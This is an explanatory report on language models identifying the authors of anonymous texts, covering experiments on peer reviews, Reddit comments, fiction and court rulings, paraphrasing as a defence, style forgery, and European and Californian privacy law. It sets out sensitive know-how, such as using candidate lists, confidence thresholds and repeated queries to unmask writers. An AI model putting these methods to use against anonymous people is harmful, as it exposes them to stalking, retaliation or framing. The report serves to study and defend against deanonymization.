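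This is far better than chance, but the 28% is only seven of 25 reviews, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 48%. DAS always returns a ranking, so an attacker gets 20 reviews with no indication of which, if any, are right. The model was told to compare writing style, but reviewers tend to receive papers in their own field, so shared subject matter may have helped. A correct link doesn't reveal the reviewer's name, but it gives the attacker a second text to search for clues.

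Zhang and Zhang got higher scores on older collections. With 1,500 bloggers and ten posts from each, the top five results included a post by the right person 74% of the time, and the top 20 did 94% of the time. Without the knockout rounds, those figures fell to 40% and 68%. For emails from the energy company Enron, the top 20 included one by the right person 88% of the time, but each of the 174 writers had 50 emails in the collection, so any of the writer's 49 other emails counted as correct.

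*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) calls existing studies of authorship inference by language models unreliable, partly because they don't clearly separate the test texts from the models' training data. This is a serious concern for the blogs and emails, which have been public for about two decades, but less so for the ICLR reviews, because a model that had memorized a review still wouldn't have seen its author's name.

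### Court rulings

Swiss courts remove names from rulings before publishing them, but the rulings still describe people's lives in detail. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) had language models guess who was involved in 7,673 rulings by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Only the court could check the answers. Two small models trained on legal text identified one person, and the other models identified no one. The researchers also tried GPT-4 on the 50 most promising rulings, and it kept answering that the person was not in the text.

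The models did much better on Wikipedia biographies with the names removed. In 71% of cases, at least one of GPT-4's five guesses matched part of the name, although the scoring was generous and would have accepted "Max Orwell" for George Orwell. These people had long Wikipedia articles, which models are trained on, while few people in court rulings are so well known.

To test whether the models failed because they lacked information, Nyffenegger and colleagues used seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand from newspaper reports. The models named nobody when given only the ruling. When the researchers added about 1,700 news articles and a program that retrieved the most relevant passages, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, though it gave a full name for only one. It missed the two that the researchers had found easiest.

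The seven cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how many of the other rulings are vulnerable, but they suggest that GPT-4 could already combine the clues once it had them. Other researchers had broken the anonymity of some Swiss rulings without a language model. According to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, a University of Zurich team did it by mining large sets of public data, including 122,218 Supreme Court decisions. Nyffenegger and colleagues note that such database matching had worked only in very specific ways, mainly to identify companies.

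In 2023 the researchers judged the risk from language models to be minimal in the vast majority of cases, because a large-scale attack would need considerable resources. Much of the effort in their seven cases went into finding the right articles, which an agent with web search can now do. They expected search tools to raise the risk and urged courts to repeat such tests regularly before publishing.

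## April to November 2026: naming an author from a single text

The attacks of early 2026 worked by searching the web or comparing accounts. In April, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that a model could name her without doing either. Whenever a new model comes out, Piper gives it some of her unpublished drafts and asks who wrote them. This time she gave Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, the 125-word opening of a column about another country's political television. Claude named Piper as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed the political writer Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

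In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper explains how she ruled out the possibility that Claude had taken her name from her account. She had memory switched off, had entered nothing about herself in her settings, and used incognito mode. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and so did Piper when she sent the text through the API, the interface that programmers use. One reader who repeated the test at first got Alexander and Yglesias too, then noticed that most of the guesses were writers listed in the reader's own settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

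Piper also tried texts unlike her published work. Claude named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to name her. ChatGPT also named her from the film review and the essay, though the essay was about competitive debating, which may have been a clue.

Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. But when she gave it one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed two other members of the group, one of them Piper herself. She suspects that friends pick up one another's writing habits. A reader suggested that Claude guesses Piper because she is known for running this test, which would explain some of her results but not other people's.

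One of those people was Patrick Stevens, a self-described minor internet personality. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens reports that Claude reliably named Stevens as the writer of two new paragraphs about a wrestling move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject Stevens had hardly mentioned online. The prompt gave Claude some help by mentioning that another copy of Claude had already identified the writer. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers repeated the test with a passage from his 2019 book. That is weaker evidence, because Claude may have seen the book in training. Others had less success, and Claude recognized at least one of them only from texts on the writer's usual subjects.

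Earlier models had shown some of this ability, which enthusiasts call "truesight". The *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* on the writer Gwern's website links to related work on language models from as early as 2023. Some months before Piper's test, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight asked ten chatbots who had written an unpublished post. Claude 4.5 Opus and the Chinese model Kimi K2 correctly named Dynomight, and five of the other eight guessed Scott Alexander. A reader then tried a 2024 version of Llama that had no chatbot training. It answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", probably because a sign-up form on the blog had once used that spelling.

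All of these people chose their own texts, and people are more likely to post a striking success online than a failure. Measuring the ability required many texts by people who had not come forward after a model recognized them.

### 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues ran such a test in the autumn of 2026. They gave each model one text and asked for the author's name, the evidence for it and a confidence score. The models had no web access, other tools, writing samples or list of candidates. The researchers used APIs because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had quoted the user's email address in an early run while identifying that user's writing. The texts were:

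- 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference
- 398 reviews for other conferences, which six researchers had written and contributed themselves
- 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals that publish them, including 90 from Nature's family of journals
- 120 new papers on language technology
- 206 stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors
- 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words, by 870 users

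They removed names and other direct identifiers but left the citations in. They tested two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows how often each model named the right person. For a paper, naming any of its authors counted as correct. For a Reddit comment, the model had to give the exact username.

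| Texts | Fable | Opus | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Contributed reviews | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Journal reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Papers | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

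Guessing at random among the ICML reviewers would succeed about 0.03% of the time. The ICML figures allow for variations in names, such as an abbreviated first name or missing middle name. With exact matching, Fable scores 50.2%.

The prompt allowed the author to be anyone in the world, but the texts narrowed the candidates. Only a specialist could write a technical review of a machine learning paper, and many of these specialists have published a lot. The Reddit sample was also unusual. Claude had helped to choose 32 forums likely to contain long posts, and most Reddit comments are far shorter than 200 words. Fable named the user behind 79% of comments on a forum for the programming language C++, but only 13% on one where people ask anthropologists questions.

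A correct username may not reveal who owns the account. But when someone opens a second account to write about an illness, a model that names their first account exposes them if that account is under their real name or a web agent can find its owner.

The score on journal reviews is low because many of the reviews appear to be AI-written. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the human reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Excluding them raises Fable's accuracy from 21.4% to 39.3%. Its accuracy reached 78% on the reviews from Nature's journals, which often recruit prominent experts.

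### Ruling out memorized texts

A model trained on a signed text could name the author without using any features of the writing. Desai and colleagues addressed this in two ways.

The first was to use private texts. Nobody had published the ICML reviews or their authors' names. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, could study them because he had been a program chair of the conference. He ran that part alone, with approval from a university ethics board, and the others never saw the reviews. The six contributors' names had never been public either, although the text of 19 of their 398 reviews was online.

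The second was to use texts that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Opus could not have seen any of them, yet it named an author of 35% of the papers and the user behind 17% of the Reddit comments. The evidence for Fable is slightly weaker. Its main training data ended in June, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, after these texts were online, and later stages of training could in principle have included some of them. That cannot explain its results on the ICML reviews, which were private. Fable, Opus and Argon also did better on those reviews than on the stories and Reddit comments, whereas recalling published texts would have produced the opposite result.

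The models have learned the person's other writing. For the 2012 attack on bloggers, someone had to collect signed samples and turn them into measurements. Training now does this for anyone whose writing is in the data, before an attacker has chosen a target. Taking old posts offline does not remove what an existing model has learned from them.

### Whom the models recognize

If the models rely on what they learned in training, they should do best on people who wrote a lot of the training text. Fable's results on Reddit clearly show this pattern. The researchers counted each user's posts and comments on the same forum over a year.

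| User's posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Correctly identified by Fable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 12.8% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33.1% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 53.6% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% |

For fiction, they used the number of ratings an author's books had on Goodreads, a site for readers. Fable identified 4% of stories by authors with no Goodreads profile, half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by authors with more than 10,000.

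Such counts are only a rough indication of how much of a person's writing was in the training data, which AI companies do not publish. Desai and colleagues therefore gave a model a name or username with no text, asked it to rate how well it knew that person from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers. This familiarity rating was a good predictor of whether the model could name the person from their writing. Fable named the reviewer for 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none by people it rated 0. Opus named the author for 40 of the 71 stories by writers it rated at least 1.5, but for only one of the other 135.

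The familiarity rating also predicted identification better than posting activity did. In a random pair of Reddit accounts, one that Opus identified and one that it did not, the identified account had the higher rating about 89% of the time and the higher activity 78% of the time. Fable's accuracy on an ICML reviewer correlated only weakly with the number of papers the reviewer had published (0.13) and with citations (0.11). It correlated more strongly (0.31) with how often the reviewer's name appeared near that of a machine learning conference in a large public collection of training text.

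People can use the same question to estimate their own risk, by asking a model to rate its familiarity with their name and usernames. A low rating is some reassurance, but only about that model. Opus still identified who wrote 4% of Reddit comments by users it rated below 1.5.

Longer texts are also easier to attribute. Fable identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Piper's 125 words were enough because she has published so much, and we can infer little from her case about what a model could do with 125 words from someone else.

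In a test on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, more reasoning made the biggest difference for people the model barely knew about.

| Fable's familiarity with the account | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

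The exact gain is uncertain because only 19 accounts were in the "a little familiar" group, but Opus and Argon also gained most on accounts that were a little familiar to them. The main test ran Fable at high effort, so an attacker willing to pay for more effort would have identified more people.

### What an average accuracy hides

Fable's overall accuracy on the recent public texts was 27%, but its confidence scores show that the chance of exposure varies between writers and that some of the names it gives can be trusted.

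Fable stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of these texts, and 87% of those answers were right, which implies that about 7% of its other answers were right. An attacker who ignored every answer below 25% would therefore get the right name for about 22% of the texts. Fable is underconfident, so an answer with a low stated confidence may still be very likely to be right. For example, it correctly named a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* with a stated confidence of 27%, citing the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist point about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling.

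Other models' confidence scores are less useful to an attacker. Above the same threshold, Opus was right 76% of the time, Argon 53% and Sol 52%. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time.

Repeating the question is another way to find the reliable answers. The researchers ran Fable five times on the Reddit comments. It was right every time for 25% of them, wrong every time for 63%, and right sometimes for 12%. It gave the same answer in all five runs for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were correct.

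So the average greatly understates the danger to people whose writing a model easily recognizes and overstates it for most others. Even in this sample of people who write long comments, 74% of the Reddit users were never identified by Fable. Active users also contributed more comments, which raised the average. If every user counts equally, Fable's accuracy on Reddit falls from 31% to 24%.

As with matching accounts, the 87% precision would fall if fewer of the writers could be identified. About 3% of all Fable's answers were wrong but had a confidence of at least 25%. If Fable made such mistakes at the same rate on a forum where it could recognize only one writer in 100, 10,000 comments would produce at most 100 correct names and more than 300 wrong ones. Raising the threshold from 25% to 80% would cut the wrong names to about 30, since only 0.3% of Fable's answers were wrong at that level,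 but it would also lose some of the correct ones.

### Adding a list of names

Many attackers have some idea who the candidates are. ICML published a list of its 2020 reviewers, so an author angry about a rejected paper could give a model that list to help it identify who wrote a review. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable the 3,672 names on the list, its accuracy on 2,000 of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

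A perfect attack could not have exceeded 84%, because some reviewers had asked ICML to leave their names off the list. Fable therefore identified about nine in ten of the reviews whose writers were on it. The instructions required Fable to choose a name from the list, so it could only have named the wrong person for reviews by people who had opted out. Opting out protected those reviewers from this version of the attack, but colleagues on the list might be blamed for their reviews.

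### Style or content

The nurse's post contains clues from both subject matter (the tram) and style (the word "whilst"), and a model that names an author may be using either. Piper's school report and Stevens's wrestling move suggest that models use style, because neither writer was known for the subject. The larger study has better evidence, though it does not fully separate style from subject matter.

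When a reviewer asks authors to cite the reviewer's own work, the request is an obvious content clue. Fable named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 journal reviews with such a request and 17% of the rest. These requests were rare, so roughly three quarters of Fable's correct answers on journal reviews came from reviews without one.

A model might also name someone just because it knows they work on the topic. The researchers tested this with 34 new papers that Pangram had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus different amounts of each paper and asked it to name one early-career researcher and one senior researcher.

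| What Opus received | Question | At least one author named |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

The topic alone was rarely enough to identify an author. The rise from 53% to 76% between the last two rows does not measure the effect of style, because the question changed and the full text also describes methods and data and cites earlier papers, often the authors' own. Abstracts already contain some of their authors' style, too. With only 34 papers in the test, the rise amounts to eight papers.

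The topic of a reviewed paper barely helped Opus identify the reviewer. Opus guessed correctly 2% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, and 28% of the time from the review. Dozens of people could have reviewed a given paper, so the useful clues must be in the review's content and style.

The models' own explanations cannot settle the question. Fable attributed a new *New Yorker* story to Joyce Carol Oates because of its "pairing of syntax and subject matter", which sounds reasonable. But Piper found some of the reasons she received absurd, such as ChatGPT's claim that her teenage essay was clearly by a future explainer of complex policy. Desai and colleagues had Argon check 5,414 factual claims in several models' explanations against web searches, and it found support for 96% of them. So the models rarely invented facts about the world, but a true fact in an explanation may not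 have influenced the model's answer.

### Five possible authors

Reviewers can also use a model to guess who wrote an anonymized paper. Gloire and Mitra tested this in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* on more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, using two older open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B. For each paper, they gave a model the title, the abstract and five names. One was the paper's last author, and the other four were people who worked on similar topics.

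Qwen ranked the right author first 42% of the time and Llama 40%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Qwen's accuracy rose to 69% when the other four names came from unrelated fields, so it relied heavily on the topic. Choosing among close colleagues is the more realistic test, because a reviewer who suspects anyone will usually suspect people in the field.

The paper gives more weight to a comparison with 20 graduate researchers, who judged five papers each and were right 11% of the time, which is below chance. Something about the task may have misled them, such as a wrong candidate who looked like a more obvious expert than the real author. The models were right about twice as often as chance and four times as often as these volunteers, and the comparison with chance is the safer measure of their ability.

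Gloire and Mitra also found that prominence hardly mattered. They had the model choose as many names as it needed to reach 50% total confidence, usually about two of the five. This shortlist included the paper's most published author 54% of the time and its least published author 52% of the time. Familiarity had a strong effect in the larger study, but producing a name from memory requires more familiarity than choosing from a list, where a vague idea of what each candidate works on can be enough. Publication counts are also a poor measure of familiarity, as the weak correlation among the ICML reviewers showed.

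Gloire and Mitra first let the models name anyone, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Opus 5.5 was right 53% of the time with the same kind of information, although it had two guesses and naming any of a paper's authors counted as correct.

### Paraphrasing as a defence

Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the meaning. This tests both whether rewriting protects authors from being identified and how much identification depends on style. They made two rewrites of each text and averaged the results.

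| Texts | Opus, original | Opus, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Opus lost 62% of its accuracy on the contributed reviews but less than 10% on the papers. Style therefore seems to matter a great deal for identifying the reviewers, six people who wrote about many different submissions. A paper's methods and citations survive a rewrite and are often enough to identify one of its authors. Accuracy on stories also changed little, perhaps because a writer's plots and themes are as recognizable as the writer's sentences.

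Rewriting gave the least protection to well-known authors, who were the easiest to identify. Opus rated the author as very familiar for 34 stories. It named the author correctly for 32 of these from the original text, and for an average of 27.5 after rewriting. The test may also overstate how well rewriting protects authors, because the researchers did not use Fable, the strongest model, to identify who wrote the rewritten texts, and did not tell the models they used that the texts were paraphrased.

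The journal reviews that Pangram labelled as AI-generated were much harder to attribute than these paraphrases. Some of the reviewers may have supplied only a few notes and left the reviewing itself to a model, which would leave little of their own content to recognize. But the reviews and the paraphrased texts came from different people, so the comparison doesn't show how much harder any one person would be to identify if they did the same.

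### Imitating a writer the model knows

The knowledge that lets a model recognize a writer can also help it imitate that writer. Forgers once needed samples to copy, as the volunteers who imitated Cormac McCarthy did. For each of 565 Reddit accounts, Desai and colleagues gave Opus only the username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then showed Opus each imitation as if it were a real comment and asked it to name the author.

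| Accounts | Number | Opus attributed an imitation to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar, but not identified from real comments | 219 | 4% |
| Identified, but not familiar | 31 | 16% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

Opus had to have learned how the person writes, not just be familiar with them, and the best sign of this was recognizing a real comment. One weakness of the test is that Opus judged its own work. It may have detected features that it associates with a username but that no human reader or other model would notice.

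Even so, the result limits what a correct-looking attribution can prove. Someone who wants to get a well-known user into trouble could ask a model for an offensive comment in that user's style, post it from a new account, and offer a model's attribution as evidence that the user wrote it. The prolific writers whom models identify most reliably are also the most exposed to this, and a confidence score would not reveal the forgery.

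## 2016 to 2026: what law, platforms and publishers of data have done

Fable named the writers of more than half of the ICML reviews, although the reviewers had expected to stay anonymous. European data protection law covers unsigned texts like these only if someone could realistically identify the writer, which depends partly on cost. As identification gets cheaper, the law may therefore come to cover texts that it previously did not.

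### Means reasonably likely to be used

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". An organization that holds such data needs a legal basis for using them, and must inform the people concerned and respond to their requests for access or deletion. These rules don't apply to anonymous data. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so a stranger who privately asks a chatbot about the nurse may be exempt even when the forum's operator is not.

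Courts decide whether a person is identifiable by considering all the means that the data holder or someone else is "reasonably likely" to use for identification. They weigh factors such as cost, time and the available technology.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied this test in 2016 after Patrick Breyer sued the German government over its websites' visitor logs. The logs recorded dynamic IP addresses, which internet providers assign to customers and change from time to time. The government could not identify a visitor from the address alone, but the internet provider could. The court ruled in *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016) that such an address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help. SCL's *Breyer*, a legal commentary, explains that the operator could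 obtain the information through legal channels after a cyberattack.

The Court also said that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and man-power", because the risk of identification is then insignificant.

A later case applied the test to prose. In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office accused a Greek scientist of fraud in a press release that left out her name. Wahl (2025) recounts in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* that the release did give her age, gender and nationality, the size of her grant, and that her father worked at the same university. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that she was identifiable, and a lower court later awarded her €50,000, partly for the release's implication that she was guilty. Greek courts have cleared her of all the charges.

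### Comments sent to Deloitte

*EDPS v SRB* was a dispute over who has to be able to identify the writer. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the writers beforehand. Some of the writers complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors EU institutions.

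The EDPS argued that coded comments are always personal data as long as somebody holds the key. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) reports that the Court rejected this. The answer can differ between holders of the same text, as the full judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, sets out:

| Who has the comments | Are they personal data? |
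|---|---|
| The SRB, which kept the key | Yes |
| Deloitte, which received only the codes | No, if Deloitte can neither undo the coding nor identify the writers by cross-checking other information |
| Someone to whom Deloitte passes them | Yes, if it cannot be ruled out that this recipient has reasonable means of identifying the writers |

In the last case, the law also covers the act of passing the comments on. This addresses regulators' concern that an organization could escape the law by stripping out names and handing the data to an outsider. The SRB still lost on the duty to inform, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and could identify everyone.

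The Court also held that opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who expresses them. It relied on an earlier ruling that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are information about the examiner as well as the candidate. By the same reasoning, a peer review is information about the reviewer, so the only remaining question is whether anyone can identify the reviewer.

### When identification costs a few dollars

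Suppose an investigator needs three hours to trace a pseudonymous account and charges $20 an hour. Tracing 10,000 accounts would cost $600,000 and take about 15 working years, which a court could easily call disproportionate. The web agent that Lermen and colleagues built cost $1 to $4 per profile, or $10,000 to $40,000 for the same accounts, and can make many attempts at once. The agent would fail on many of the accounts, but cost no longer rules out the attempt.

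The result still depends on the writer and the reader. The nurse's post about the tram narrows the writer to several thousand nurses in one city, which is not enough to identify anyone. But the hospital has a staff rota, and if it shows that only one nurse on that ward was working a third night in a row, the post is probably personal data for the hospital.

A publisher of many texts has a harder problem, because it can't easily tell which writers a model will recognize. Fable always recognized some of the Reddit users but never recognized most of them. A collection could therefore contain personal data about some of its writers and anonymous text by the rest. Neither *Breyer* nor *EDPS v SRB* sets a percentage at which a probable match makes someone identifiable, so a cautious publisher would treat the whole collection as personal data.

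If a country banned deanonymization, a company might use the exception for legally prohibited identification to argue that its data had become anonymous, because nobody could lawfully identify the writers. But the Court's test is whether the risk of identification is insignificant "in reality", and a ban does little to reduce the risk that a stalker will use a chatbot to identify someone.

The same test can apply to a model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in an opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chances of identifying people from it and of extracting their data by asking it questions are both insignificant. A model that names a writer from an unpublished paragraph seems hard to call anonymous by that standard, though the board was mainly concerned with the extraction of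 training data.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Information would not be personal data for an organization that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

That last point conflicts with the Court's answer about later recipients. Suppose a company with no means of tracing the writers of a million forum posts removes the usernames and publishes the posts. Readers with a web agent could identify some of the writers, so publication would be a use of personal data under *EDPS v SRB*, but the company could argue otherwise under the Commission's text. In a joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said went against the Court's rulings and would weaken the protection of individuals.

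The member states' governments agreed. The Council of the EU announced their position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that it keeps the existing definition. The position also adds rules on pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes or other substitutes. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the EDPB would give technical and legal advice, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

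The existing definition therefore still applied in early December 2026. Final negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed on its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. What that position will be is still open. In *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had proposed to the package's privacy rules.

The governments also want to let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", while keeping people's right to object. For someone worried about authorship attribution, this may matter as much as the definition, because an objection made after training comes too late.

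### Facts that a text reveals indirectly

European law gives extra protection to data about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A 2022 ruling extended this protection to data from which people can infer such facts. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded organizations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration could include the name of the person's spouse or partner, from which readers could infer the person's sexual orientation.

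In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), often called *OT*, the Court of Justice of the EU treated publishing the names of people's partners as a use of sensitive data. VBB's *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that this was because a reader can deduce something about a person's sex life or orientation from their partner's name, even though a name is not sensitive by itself. The law firm newsletter Out-Law reports that the court also found the publication an unjustified and serious interference with privacy.

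In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt complained that European law gave people little control over inferences about them, and the ruling partly addressed this. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a company that wrongly infers an illness from someone's posts can't defend itself by pointing out that the person is healthy.

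It is hard to decide which texts should count as sensitive data. Huang and colleagues' tests showed that even a request for low-sodium food can reveal a medical condition. If every text from which a good model can infer such a fact is sensitive, then a hotel's ordinary booking emails are too. The GDPR generally forbids using sensitive data without explicit consent or another specific justification, and hotels could hardly operate if that applied to every message. One exception covers facts that people have "manifestly made public", but it is unclear whether someone who posts a clue has made public what a model can infer from it.

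The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see these inferences. This includes inferences the business made itself, even from public records that it would not have to disclose. The business can still keep its method secret if the method is a trade secret.

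If an advertising company infers from a Californian's posts that she is pregnant and adds this to her profile, the California Consumer Privacy Act lets her ask to see the inference, but she has to know which company to ask. She may not be able to have it deleted, because the right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the company produced this inference itself. The act covers only businesses that are large or deal heavily in personal data, so it doesn't apply to a former partner who runs the same posts through a chatbot.

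### What has happened outside experiments

The public record of people using language models to profile or unmask others is limited. Much of it comes from AI companies' reports on misuse, which include only what the companies detected and chose to publish.

The clearest case of profiling is in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report. A Russian-speaking criminal used Claude to analyse data that malware had stolen from people's computers, and to profile the victims from their browsing. The victims were private individuals, but the criminal already had their data and was not trying to identify an anonymous writer.

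Two OpenAI reports from 2025 describe attempts to use ChatGPT against critics of the Chinese government. In February, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to edit sales material and fix code for a surveillance tool. According to that material, the tool collected posts about protests in Western countries from sites such as X, Facebook and Reddit, and passed reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the tool. In October, it described one user who asked ChatGPT to find out who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another who wanted to identify the organizers of a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information. These cases are good evidence that people want to use models this way, but neither report describes a critic who lost their anonymity as a result.

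The best-known recent attempt to unmask an author is the *New York Times* reporter John Carreyrou's 2026 effort to identify Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. It did not depend on a language model. According to Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*, software for comparing writing styles gave unsatisfactory results, so Carreyrou examined vocabulary, hyphenation and British spellings by hand. He concluded that Nakamoto was the computer scientist Adam Back. Nobody has confirmed the identification, and Back has to keep denying it whether it is right or wrong.

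Piper and the others whom Claude recognized in the spring were testing it on their own writing, so those cases are evidence of what a model can do but not of misuse. Without better evidence, claims that governments or employers already use chatbots to identify anonymous critics from their prose are speculation.

The small number of documented cases of misuse is only weak reassurance. A person whose employer confronts them about an anonymous post may never learn how the employer found it. An attacker who runs a model on their own computer leaves no logs for an AI company to examine. Even on a company's servers, a request to summarize someone's posts looks much like ordinary work.

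### Limits on bulk access

Reddit has restricted bulk access more than most forums. In 2023 it began charging for heavy use of its API and cut off Pushshift, an archive from which researchers had downloaded years of posts. Pushshift later regained access, but only for Reddit's moderators. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, accusing it of collecting posts without permission. Reddit's motives were largely commercial, since it sells Google and OpenAI access to its posts for use in AI products.

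Such limits make it harder to assemble a new pool of candidates like the 89,000 Hacker News users whom Lermen and colleagues searched. They do much less to hinder a web agent that looks for one person at a time through ordinary search engines, and they don't hinder someone who pastes a single comment into a chatbot and asks who wrote it.

They also came too late for older posts. People had already downloaded Pushshift's archives and still share copies, which Reddit can't withdraw. When a user deletes a comment from Reddit, it stays in those copies and in whatever a model learned from it. Sales to AI companies also continue to supply the newest posts to the models best able to identify who wrote them.

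### Withholding or testing a dataset

Lermen and colleagues note that the only generally effective way to protect supposedly anonymous tables of data has been not to release them. Netflix eventually did this, cancelling a second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from a US regulator, though copies of the first dataset still circulate. Researchers who study deanonymization now often withhold material too. Lermen and colleagues, for example, did not publish their agent or its exact prompts. Withholding the agent offers limited protection, since by their own account they simply gave an existing model a summary of a profile and asked who it was.

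Withholding all text would be a serious loss, because interviews, court rulings and medical notes are valuable to researchers and the public. Publishers can instead try to identify people in the text before releasing it. The UK's data protection regulator recommends a "motivated intruder" test, which checks whether a reasonably competent person with no special skills or prior knowledge could identify someone using the internet, libraries and ordinary enquiries. In 2026 such a person can also use a web agent, so a test without one would be too easy to pass.

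A small test that identifies nobody is weak evidence that a large collection is safe. If an agent tries 300 records and identifies nobody, the true identification rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. In a collection of 100,000 records, that would be about 1,000 people. The test also has to count probable but unverified matches. Publishers could check these by asking the people concerned, which outside researchers usually can't do.

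Even a thorough test covers only the models available at the time. A publisher can take a dataset down when a stronger model appears, but other people will have copies, and some models may have trained on it. Sensitive interviews are safer on the publisher's own system, where approved researchers can read them and the publisher can end access later. This prevents copying only if the system also blocks exports.

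### Anonymous peer review

Scientific publishers have been releasing more anonymous text. ICLR publishes its reviews, and in 2025 *Nature* began publishing the reviewers' reports for every newly submitted research paper it accepts. Reviewers can sign their reports or stay anonymous. Publishing reviews lets readers see how a paper was judged, but it also gives anyone with a language model more unsigned text to try to attribute. Reviewers who stay anonymous may be less prominent than those who sign, and so harder for a model to name.

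Conferences can make attribution harder by not publishing lists of reviewers. ICML's list raised Fable's accuracy from 55% to 76%, so keeping such a list private would reduce attribution but not prevent it. Reviewers would lose the public credit that the list gives them, but this is a small disadvantage. Journals could also publish an editor's summary in place of the reviews, or offer to paraphrase them. In Desai and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing protected reviewers better than it protected other writers, but an editor would have to check that the paraphrase kept the criticism.

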